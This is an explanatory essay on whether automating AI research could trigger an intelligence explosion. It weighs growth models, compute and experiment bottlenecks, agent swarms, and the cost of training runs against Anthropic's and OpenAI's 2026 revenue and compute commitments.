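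The disagreement with Eth and Davidson is also smaller than it looks, because they ask what would happen after full automation, when doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. On the 9 per cent figure, doubling efficiency now increases research effort by less than 50 per cent. Both findings could be correct, and the loop could become self-sustaining as AI took over the remaining work.

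Naam expects AI systems to improve themselves without human help at some point, but he doubts that even full automation would start a runaway loop. He thinks that would require accelerating returns and probably a major conceptual breakthrough. If he means that each discovery must make the next one easier, the growth model doesn't require this. In the example with r at 1.2, every doubling is harder than the last and progress still accelerates. If he means that the loop as a whole must get stronger, he is right, but automating more of the research might achieve this without a conceptual breakthrough.

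### A million researchers and one hard problem

The growth model assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers is useful. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam compares this assumption with experiments in which many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) work in parallel. He finds that extra agents help solve many problems quickly, but help much less with problems that are too hard for one agent, and the gains there soon shrink and may stop altogether. He concludes that even billions of copies of today's models might not make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

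In the growth model, this amounts to a low λ. If β is 0.5 and λ falls from 0.6 to 0.2, r falls from 1.2 to 0.4, and each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the last instead of 7 per cent less time. Naam has identified one of the least certain assumptions in the case for an explosion. But his comparison extrapolates to a billion agents from far smaller experiments. It also relies on curves that describe present models, whereas the AI researchers in an explosion would keep getting better.

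How much extra copies of an AI would help also depends on what AI research consists of. Hanson argued, against Yudkowsky, that innovation comes mostly from many small improvements. If Hanson is right, AI research is largely a collection of separate, moderately difficult problems, and Naam agrees that large numbers of agents are useful for those. If progress instead depends on a few deep insights, as Yudkowsky thought, extra copies help less. For a sceptic who accepts both Hanson's view of innovation and Naam's view of agents, the first therefore weakens Naam's argument.

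### Easy apples and growth spurts

So far r has been a fixed number, but it could fall as AI uses up the improvements it is best at finding. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Cunningham and Manish Shetty, compares possible improvements to apples at different heights. Agents can cheaply try thousands of ways to write instructions for a model or connect it to other software, because they learn almost at once whether a change works. The main stage of training is harder to improve, because learning whether a new method works at full scale takes a lot of time and money. Researchers may therefore have to think deeply about which methods to try.

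Rapid progress on the easy parts could then produce a spurt that soon ends. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient. Total compute falls by almost half, and improving that process further would save almost nothing. Some parts also have a ceiling. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double that. Cunningham and colleagues consider such spurts likely because they expect AI to help with some parts of training more than others. A company could therefore observe a loop strength above 1 for several months without being at the start of an explosion.

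Other forces favour acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that help one another, and an economy that spends part of its extra output on further research. In the simpler version that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of the loops add up. A software loop of 0.8, too weak by itself, would pass the threshold if economic loops added 0.3. This is a serious answer to a sceptic who has shown only that software progress cannot become explosive by itself. But the economic loops can run only as fast as companies earn money, buy chips and collect data, so the acceleration might be slow.

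### Infinity needs rounds that take no time

In the example with r at 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 45 months, at which point the equation makes software infinitely good. This can't happen, and hardly anyone expects it to. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the infinite result to the assumption that improvement is continuous, as if every discovery instantly made all the AI researchers better. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, because researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

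If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each multiplies ability by some finite amount, so ability is still finite at the end of the year, however large the steps are. For ability to become infinite in finite time, the rounds must shrink towards zero length fast enough that their total length stays finite. Rounds of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, each half as long as the last, never add up to more than 24 months, so infinitely many fit into two years. Rounds of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on (12 divided by the number of the round) also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually exceeds any limit. A hundred of them take about five years and a million take about fourteen.

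Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the lengths of the rounds of improvement add up to a finite total while the gains add up to an infinite one. Equal gains in each round are enough if the rounds shrink quickly, but even enormous gains are not enough if they don't. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can get arbitrarily short. An AI agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and the agent would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same.

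This result rules out much less than it seems to. Suppose that, in the earlier example with r at 1.2, the company can upgrade its AI researchers only once every three months. Between upgrades they do research at their old level, and the company then builds all their discoveries into the next version. Software becomes a thousand times as efficient as at the start after 30 months instead of 22. After 45 months, when the continuous equation reaches infinity, it is about a million times as efficient. The fixed generation time keeps the improvement finite, but the first two and a half years would look much the same to the people living through them.

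Ord expects progress to speed up while AI shortens the rounds, settle into a steady but much faster exponential once they can get no shorter, and level off as AI approaches some limit. He also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether ability would ever become infinite, because that depends on how the process behaves at levels nobody has reached. For example, if monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and continued in that way, ability would grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite.

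Ord does not think this makes recursive self-improvement safe. Even if AI made research only ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring progress that would otherwise take a decade.

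## Whether computing power and experiments limit automated research

Research that goes ten times as fast may need ten times as many experiments, and nearly all AI experiments run on chips. The growth model's only input is research labour, so in the model a company can speed up just by running more AI researchers. Many sceptics think the model leaves out the scarcest input. If a company has a million AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of the researchers will be waiting to test their ideas.

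*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, gives a rough estimate that full automation might multiply the AI workforce by 100. But it also cites an estimate that staff account for only 18 per cent of the cost of training a leading model, with hardware making up the rest. Free labour would therefore save less than a fifth of the budget, and the larger workforce would still have to share the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to an explosion in software alone. The AI researchers also need chips to run on, and a company cannot use those chips for experiments.

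### A thousand times the labour on the same chips

How much the shortage matters depends on how well labour can stand in for compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu describe this with a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how much compute matters at the starting point. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case more of one is of little use without more of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula would divide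 by zero, so economists use K^γ × L^(1−γ) instead.

Suppose K and L both start at 1 and γ is one half, so that F is also 1. Labour then grows a thousandfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, every exponent is −1, and F becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), which is just under 2. Other values of σ give very different results:

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
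|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 266 | No limit |

The sceptic is right that compute sets a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but the ceiling may be high. When σ is 0.83, it is 32 times the original effort, which would make software progress eight times as fast at first if λ, the allowance for duplicated work, is 0.6. The ceiling also depends heavily on γ, the starting weight of compute. Lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the ceilings in the first two rows to 10 and 100,000. Nobody knows the right weight, so showing that labour and compute are complements would not by itself rule out a fast takeoff.

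It would come close to ruling out an explosion that never slows down. Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for each case, which one can restate in terms of r, the returns to research:

- If σ is above 1, r must be greater than 1, as in the growth model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r × (1−γ) must be greater than 1. With γ at one half, r would have to exceed 2, and the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues use would fall short.
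- If σ is below 1, software can explode only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Work that nobody can hurry

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is a simpler version of the objection, which computer designers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, eight for thinking and programming and two for a training run that nobody can shorten. If AI did the eight weeks' work in an instant, the project would still take two weeks. When 20 per cent of the work cannot go faster, the whole can never go more than five times faster. In general:

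speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1−s)/n)

Here s is the share of the work that stays as slow as before, and n is how many times faster the rest becomes. If s is 0.2, making the rest ten times faster speeds up the project 3.6 times, and making it a hundred times faster speeds up the project only 4.8 times. Amdahl's law is the constant-elasticity formula with σ set to 0.5 and, in this example, γ set to 0.2. It therefore assumes that the inputs are complements, so it cannot be evidence that they are.

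The share s can also change. A company might train a smaller model, or stop a failing run after two days. The limit also applies to a single project, so a company with enough chips can run many projects at once. But a later experiment often depends on the result of an earlier one. Trammell (2026) calls this serial depth in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. More chips allow a company to run more chains of experiments at once, but shortening each chain takes better technology, such as faster chips. He imagines a factory where robots build robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

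Trammell argues that growth models have left out what he calls parallelization technology, the tools that let researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. The pace of progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or these tools. If the tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual results hold. If they improve somewhat more slowly, an explosion can still happen, but it takes longer. If they improve more slowly still, progress speeds up but does not keep accelerating.

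Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. AI researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of training, which might bring a large one-time gain. But he argues that an r above 1 in the historical data is no longer enough to establish that an explosion will follow, because human research teams never grew fast enough to show where the limit is. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and recording when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

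### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies have bought. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, but these periods add up to 25.

The method relies on how companies respond to prices. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers, so a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher. The size of that increase, relative to the change in prices, shows how well one can replace the other. In the baseline specification, when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by about 2.6 per cent (σ = 2.58), so labour and compute are strong substitutes.

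The alternative specification counts experiments instead of raw compute. As leading models grow, realistic tests of new ideas may have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide research compute by the compute used for training, which gives the number of experiments a company could run at close to full scale. With this measure, they estimate σ at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make experiments and labour perfect complements.

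An invented example shows how the same spending can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company doubles its spending on research compute for each dollar it pays in wages. It now has 20 times as much compute per researcher. Quantity has risen by a larger factor than price has fallen, so compute and labour look like substitutes. But suppose the leading training run also uses 100 times as much compute as before. One experiment at that scale now costs ten times as much, and the company can afford only a fifth as many per researcher. Quantity has fallen by a smaller factor than price has risen, so experiments and labour look like complements.

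The data are too weak to show which reading is right, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. The headcounts also include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

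| Data or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting full-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted using local wage levels | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 estimate is below the threshold of 1, while the rest of its column is above it. Its margin of error includes 1, so it does not establish that labour and compute are complements, but even the baseline answer depends on how one prices a chip. They add that if the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, yet doing so changed it completely.

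Much depends on whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones, which Josephson calls a key crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the sceptic some support, since much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that work better with more compute. Suppose one method saves 10 per cent of the compute at any size, while another saves nothing on a small model and half on a large one. Even a million researchers would choose the first method if they could run only small tests, although the second saves more on large models.

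### The complexity brake and lossy self-improvement

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave a different reason to expect a slowdown, which he called the complexity brake. He argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. A study found that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and then declined, which seems to support his argument.

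Patents are weak evidence because they vary widely in importance. The brake is mostly the claim that research gets harder, which r already accounts for. But complexity also makes experiments harder to avoid. A system with 10 parts has 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and one with 100 parts has 4,950. As training methods accumulate, a change that works by itself may do harm when combined with others, and often the only way to find out is to train the whole model.

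The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes up Allen's argument in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, which he published in March 2026. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and expects the help to grow. But an explosion, he says, requires a loop that runs by itself, gets stronger with each round and loses nothing to friction. He expects friction to weaken all three, so that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. He gives three sources of friction:

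1. **Narrow targets.** Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a lower error does not always make a model more useful. The best researchers combine many ideas without spoiling anything that already works. In the later stages of training, Lambert says, over 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance.
2. **Crowding.** Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. People also struggle to direct them. A researcher can find useful work for three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day.
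3. **Competition for resources.** Managers decide who gets the chips, and they are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth to AI systems working by themselves.

Lambert has first-hand experience of this work, and his account of narrow targets is persuasive. It would explain how AI could be very good at speeding up a program but contribute little to the next generation of models. His argument about crowding now looks weaker. He wrote that it would be nearly impossible to channel 10,000 artificial workers at one problem. Six months later, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents working in parallel had solved a Millennium Prize problem. No person had to think of 10,000 tasks, because agents can divide up the work themselves. But a proof needs no training runs, so this result is weak evidence about research in which all the agents would need chips for experiments.

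### What more agents add

It is also unclear how many of the 10,000 agents were necessary. Naam points out in his essay on swarms of agents that someone still has to measure how much the additional agents contributed. He compares several rates of diminishing returns. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. If returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds only a fixed amount of output, which is too little to sustain a loop in which research keeps getting harder.

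By Naam's account, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in labour would make it improve about 14,000 times as fast. If the speed of improvement instead rose with labour to the power of 0.2, the same increase would make it only four times as fast. This difference matters more than any plausible disagreement about the model's other numbers.

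Naam's most relevant figures come from OpenAI, which, per researcher, used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. One would expect this gap if chips limited the number of experiments, but also if the agents put their extra effort into designing better ones, since the figures don't measure how informative each experiment was.

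Tests of agent teams suggest the same thing, but they are already dated. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes an experiment with four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of reasoning problems. The researchers compared a single agent with five kinds of team, using the same total compute for each. The single agent nearly always did at least as well, apparently because agents lose information when they hand work to each other. Teams did better when the input was badly corrupted, and they helped weaker models more.

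None of those models had learned to work in a team. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, giving them shared goals and tools for exchanging messages. The Stanford result may therefore apply less well to the swarms of late 2026. The article still says the benefits will hold only "up to a point", and warns that swarms may be prone to groupthink. Trammell has a similar worry about copies of one model. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

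### Getting more out of the same chips

People who expect a fast takeoff reply that a clever researcher needs fewer experiments and less computing power for each. Even *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* accepts that superhuman researchers would learn more from each test and might use tests on small models to work out how to build a large one.

Suppose a company has enough research compute for one full-scale experiment. If its researchers can draw reliable conclusions from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand experiments instead. Whitfill and Wu include this scaling factor in their alternative model and find that it doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion as long as it stays at a thousand. But if AI researchers learn to extrapolate from models a ten-thousandth of the size, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments. Some innovations only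 help at large scale, which limits how small the experiments can be, though nobody knows where that limit is.

Choosing experiments better can bring a similar gain. If one idea in 20 works, a hundred experiments yield five improvements. Researchers who could rule out hopeless ideas in advance might raise the success rate to one in four and get 25. If the company also ran ten times as many experiments on the same chips, it would get 50 times as many improvements. The success rate cannot rise above 100 per cent, so gains from better selection are limited, but a one-time gain of that size could be enough for a year of very fast progress.

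Better software can also get more out of the same chips. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent, and Lambert expects AI to help engineers use their chips more fully. Whether such gains relieve the bottleneck depends on what the experiments are for. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can test ideas on a model as good as last year's with half the chips. But if it uses the better software to train a more capable model on all its chips, a full-scale test of the new model takes as much compute as one of the old model did.

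METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that compute has not stopped AI from speeding up research so far. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR as guessing that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration, and as ruling out faster growth in training compute as the cause. However, Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing at the usual rate, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if that growth stopped.

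### How fast the supply of chips can grow

The ceilings in the first table assume a fixed number of chips. If labour is plentiful and σ is below 1, research effort rises in proportion to compute. If compute kept growing about 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, a ceiling of 2 would rise to nearly 7 after one year and about 22 after two. Research would therefore keep advancing, but at a pace that the chip industry sets.

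AI might speed up the chip industry as well. Forethought estimates that each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. It estimates that, once AI does the work, chip design has a 65 per cent chance of accelerating by itself and chip production an 80 per cent chance. In one of its scenarios, which fits the compute objection well, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down. Progress accelerates again only later, through better chips and perhaps more factories.

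Such a pause could last for years, because new chip factories take that long to build and companies will eventually run out of existing factories to switch to AI chips. Chips also need electricity, and Cunningham and colleagues warned in September 2026 that a shortage of power or capital may eventually limit the growth of compute. Automated researchers could design a better chip or power station much faster than people can, but somebody would still have to build it. If their experiments need more compute, the takeoff can go no faster than this construction.

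## Who pays for the largest training runs

Somebody has to pay for that construction and for the chips that go into it. Some sceptics expect the money to run out before a takeoff can start. They reason as follows:

1. Each generation of AI has needed more compute than the last, so superintelligence would need training runs far larger than any so far.
2. A company has to pay for a run before it has anything to sell. The money comes from customers of its earlier models, or from investors who expect future customers to repay them.
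3. A new model stays ahead of its rivals for only a few months. Competitors then offer something as good for less, and some of them give it away.
4. So the larger a run is, the less likely its sales are to cover its cost.
5. Investors will eventually notice this and stop paying, and the runs will stop growing before AI can take over its own development.

An AI model could be very useful and still be a poor investment, as airlines have been. Airlines have carried billions of passengers but made very little money for their shareholders, because a rival can usually offer the same seat for less.

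### What the price of a run leaves out

The figure people quote for the cost of training a model can leave out most of the money needed to train it. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $40 billion and its chips last four years. A four-month training run takes up a twelfth of that time, so an accountant might put the cost of the run at $3.3 billion, plus electricity. But somebody has to provide the whole $40 billion before the run can start, and the company then needs profitable work for the chips during the other 44 months.

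Experiments and failed runs add to the cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and that less than half of this went to the final training runs of the models it released.

In October 2026, Anthropic filed for an initial public offering (IPO) and disclosed that it had spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion of this on training, research and internal use, and about $2.4 billion on serving paying customers. The split is partly guesswork, because Anthropic runs all its chips as one pool and does not disclose how it divides them.

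Comparing a model's sales with the cost of its final training run alone makes the business look more profitable than it is, while counting the cost of the whole data centre makes it look less profitable, because the same chips can later serve customers or train the next model.

### What a model has to earn

An invented example shows which quantities matter. Suppose a model costs $10 billion and sells at a gross margin of 50 per cent, which means that half of every dollar of sales is left after the company has paid for the computing that serves its customers. If the model leads the market for four months and earns nothing afterwards, it must sell $20 billion's worth in those four months to break even. That is a rate of $60 billion a year. With a lead of twelve months, $20 billion a year is enough. In general:

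annual sales needed = cost of the model ÷ (gross margin × length of the lead in years)

A margin of 50 per cent now looks too low for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 85 cents of every dollar after paying to serve its customers. It kept 66 cents after also paying for marketing and the fees of the cloud companies that resell its models. A year earlier, the same calculations gave 12 cents and 2 cents. Higher margins make the $10 billion model much easier to pay for:

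| Length of the lead | Sales needed at a 50% margin | At 66% | At 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | $60 billion a year | $45 billion | $35 billion |
| Twelve months | $20 billion a year | $15 billion | $12 billion |

Anthropic had sales of $17 billion from July to September 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year. At that rate it could earn back the cost of a $10 billion model within four months, if it had no other costs. This credits every sale to the newest model, but an investor needs to know how much lower sales would have been without it. If the company would have sold $50 billion a year with its old model, the new one has added only $18 billion a year and takes about ten months to pay for itself at a 66 per cent margin. If customers would otherwise have left for a rival, the new model has added far more than $18 billion a year.

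The example is also too harsh in one respect, because sales don't stop when a lead ends. Suppose they halve in each four-month period after that. The model then sells as much after losing its lead as it did while ahead, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. The sales rate it needs at the start therefore falls from $60 billion a year to $30 billion.

### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no rival clearly caught up with it until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus a year later. Other leads have been much shorter. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open model, which anybody can download and run. DeepSeek reported that R1 was about as good as o1 at mathematics and programming. It charged about $2 for a million tokens of R1's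 output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1's. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind.

Followers have an easier job because they know what is possible. They can also train their own models on the leader's answers, which is called distillation. They have to pay the leader for those answers, so some of Anthropic's customers may be trying to replace it. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic has not disclosed what share of its revenue comes from distillation.

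Any fixed level of AI ability also gets cheaper quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of matching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. At the median rate, work that costs a dollar today would cost two cents in a year.

The falling price of existing abilities has so far cost the leading companies little. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, less than 4 per cent of its third-quarter sales. Customers moved to better models and used them far more, rather than buying last year's abilities for a fiftieth of the price. According to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian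 Express, 2026), a group of customers who had spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier were now spending about $900.

This can last only while customers want something better than an open model can offer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that some investors already doubt that this demand will continue, because cheaper open tools are getting good enough to threaten Anthropic's growth.

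### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 is the best example of a large training run that did not find a market. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model so far. To build it into their own software through OpenAI's API, developers had to pay $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million tokens of output, respectively 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o, the company's standard model. The improvement was modest. In April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API in July, and pointed developers to the much cheaper GPT-4.1, which it said did as well or better on many important tasks.

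GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and was clearly better than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train it. Epoch AI attributed this to the extra training that companies give a model after the main stage to teach it to reason through problems. In 2025 this extra training improved models more per dollar than a bigger main stage did, and companies had so far spent little on it, so they could increase it quickly. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken longer and cost more, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release a model soon. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary and thought that GPT-6 would probably need more.

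GPT-4.5 shows, as the sceptics argue, that a very large training run can produce a model too expensive to sell. But OpenAI made a better model with a smaller run six months later, so the sceptics' assumption that every advance needs a larger run than the last was wrong in this case.

### Has revenue levelled off?

Robin Hanson claimed in November 2026 that AI companies' revenue from customers had levelled off and was far too low to justify their spending. These two claims need separate tests.

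Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). It had risen 144 per cent in the second quarter. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50 per cent to $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

These numbers are not equally reliable. Anthropic's come from an amended filing with the US stock-market regulator, though quarterly figures in such filings are usually unaudited. OpenAI's come from an unnamed person familiar with the company's finances. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) also explains that Anthropic includes sales through cloud companies in its revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI therefore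 comes from this difference in accounting.

Growth of 47 per cent a quarter, kept up for a year, would multiply revenue by about 4.6. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Growth therefore slowed in the third quarter from an extraordinary spring to about the pace of 2025, but revenue had not levelled off by the end of September.

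OpenAI's revenue, however, appears to have levelled off in October and November. Its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's own target. Sales had surged after GPT-6 launched in September, then stalled, largely because its successor, GPT-6.2, did not impress customers. These figures again come from unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. Anthropic's amended filing contained no sales figures for October.

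Hanson's claim fits OpenAI's sales in the autumn but neither company's in the summer. One would also expect two months of flat sales after a weak release if customers simply buy the best model available, so those months support the sceptics' point about short leads better than they support a lasting plateau. The next quarterly results may be misleading. A run rate of $50 billion a year is $12.5 billion a quarter, so OpenAI could report 25 per cent more revenue for the fourth quarter than for the third even if its sales have not increased since September.

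### The compute already on order

Hanson's stronger point is that revenue is too low for the spending. Both companies have signed contracts for compute they will need for years to come. OpenAI's contracts total around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Anthropic's total $895.4 billion, of which about $447.5 billion is due before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Of Anthropic's total, $69.8 billion is due in the first twelve months, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). That is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's sales at the third quarter's rate.

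A rough calculation shows what would happen if sales stopped growing altogether:

| Until the end of 2030, with flat sales | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | $290 billion | $200 billion |
| Compute on order | $450 billion | $750 billion |
| Shortfall | $160 billion | $550 billion |
| Money in hand | Up to $240 billion | More than $130 billion |

Anthropic's money in hand includes the proceeds of its IPO and of a private share sale alongside it. The table counts only compute costs, not salaries or other expenses. Anthropic's other costs have been about $21 billion a year, which would use up the rest of its reserves by about the end of 2030.

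Hanson is therefore right about OpenAI, which has ordered far more compute than it could pay for without rapid growth or new investors. It is already losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion in cash by 2029, including about $17 billion in 2026. Its operating losses for those two quarters already total $21 billion, though operating losses and cash burn are different measures.

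Anthropic is in a much better position. Its compute bill fell from 201 per cent of revenue to 55 per cent within a year, and it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It lost $567 million in the third, mainly because it had more customers than its own chips could serve and rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than compute ordered years ahead. But if its sales stopped growing, it could barely pay for the compute it has already ordered, let alone for anything larger.

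Some of the orders are less binding than they look. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic can cancel one of its largest deals, with SpaceX, at 90 days' notice from 2027. Many of Anthropic's own customers can leave even more easily because they have no long-term contract, and just five customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

### Earlier forecasts that the customers would not come

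Sceptics have predicted a shortage of customers before. In *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* (2023), Gary Marcus noted that the industry's revenue was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and thought it very speculative that this could ever grow a thousandfold. Three years later, Anthropic and OpenAI alone were selling at a rate of $108 billion a year, several hundred times the rumoured figure.

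In June 2024 Jim Covello, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He thought the technology was too expensive for the simple tasks it could do and not designed for the complex ones that would justify its cost. Companies now pay Anthropic billions of dollars a month, largely for help writing software, which Covello would presumably have counted as complex.

David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital made a more careful argument in the same month, in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). He took Nvidia's expected annual rate of chip sales, about $150 billion, and doubled it to cover buildings and electricity. He then doubled it again because whoever uses the chips needs a 50 per cent margin. By this estimate, the industry needed $600 billion a year from customers. Cahn did not claim that they would never pay it, so the growth since then does not refute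 him. Few sceptics expected so many customers, but the companies also ordered more chips.

### Investors and governments

If investors expect a large enough reward later, a company can train a model that its present customers could never pay for. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 5 per cent chance of being worth $20 trillion, because it might be first to automate most office work, and a 95 per cent chance of being worth nothing. If we ignore the wait and any dislike of risk, the company is worth $1 trillion to that investor today, even if it has only ever made losses.

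Investors have paid sums of this order. Anthropic's IPO on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier IPO, and valued the company at about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Nvidia, Google and others invested another $26 billion privately. Not all of this money is available for training runs, because existing shareholders sold some of the shares, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company receives nothing from those sales.

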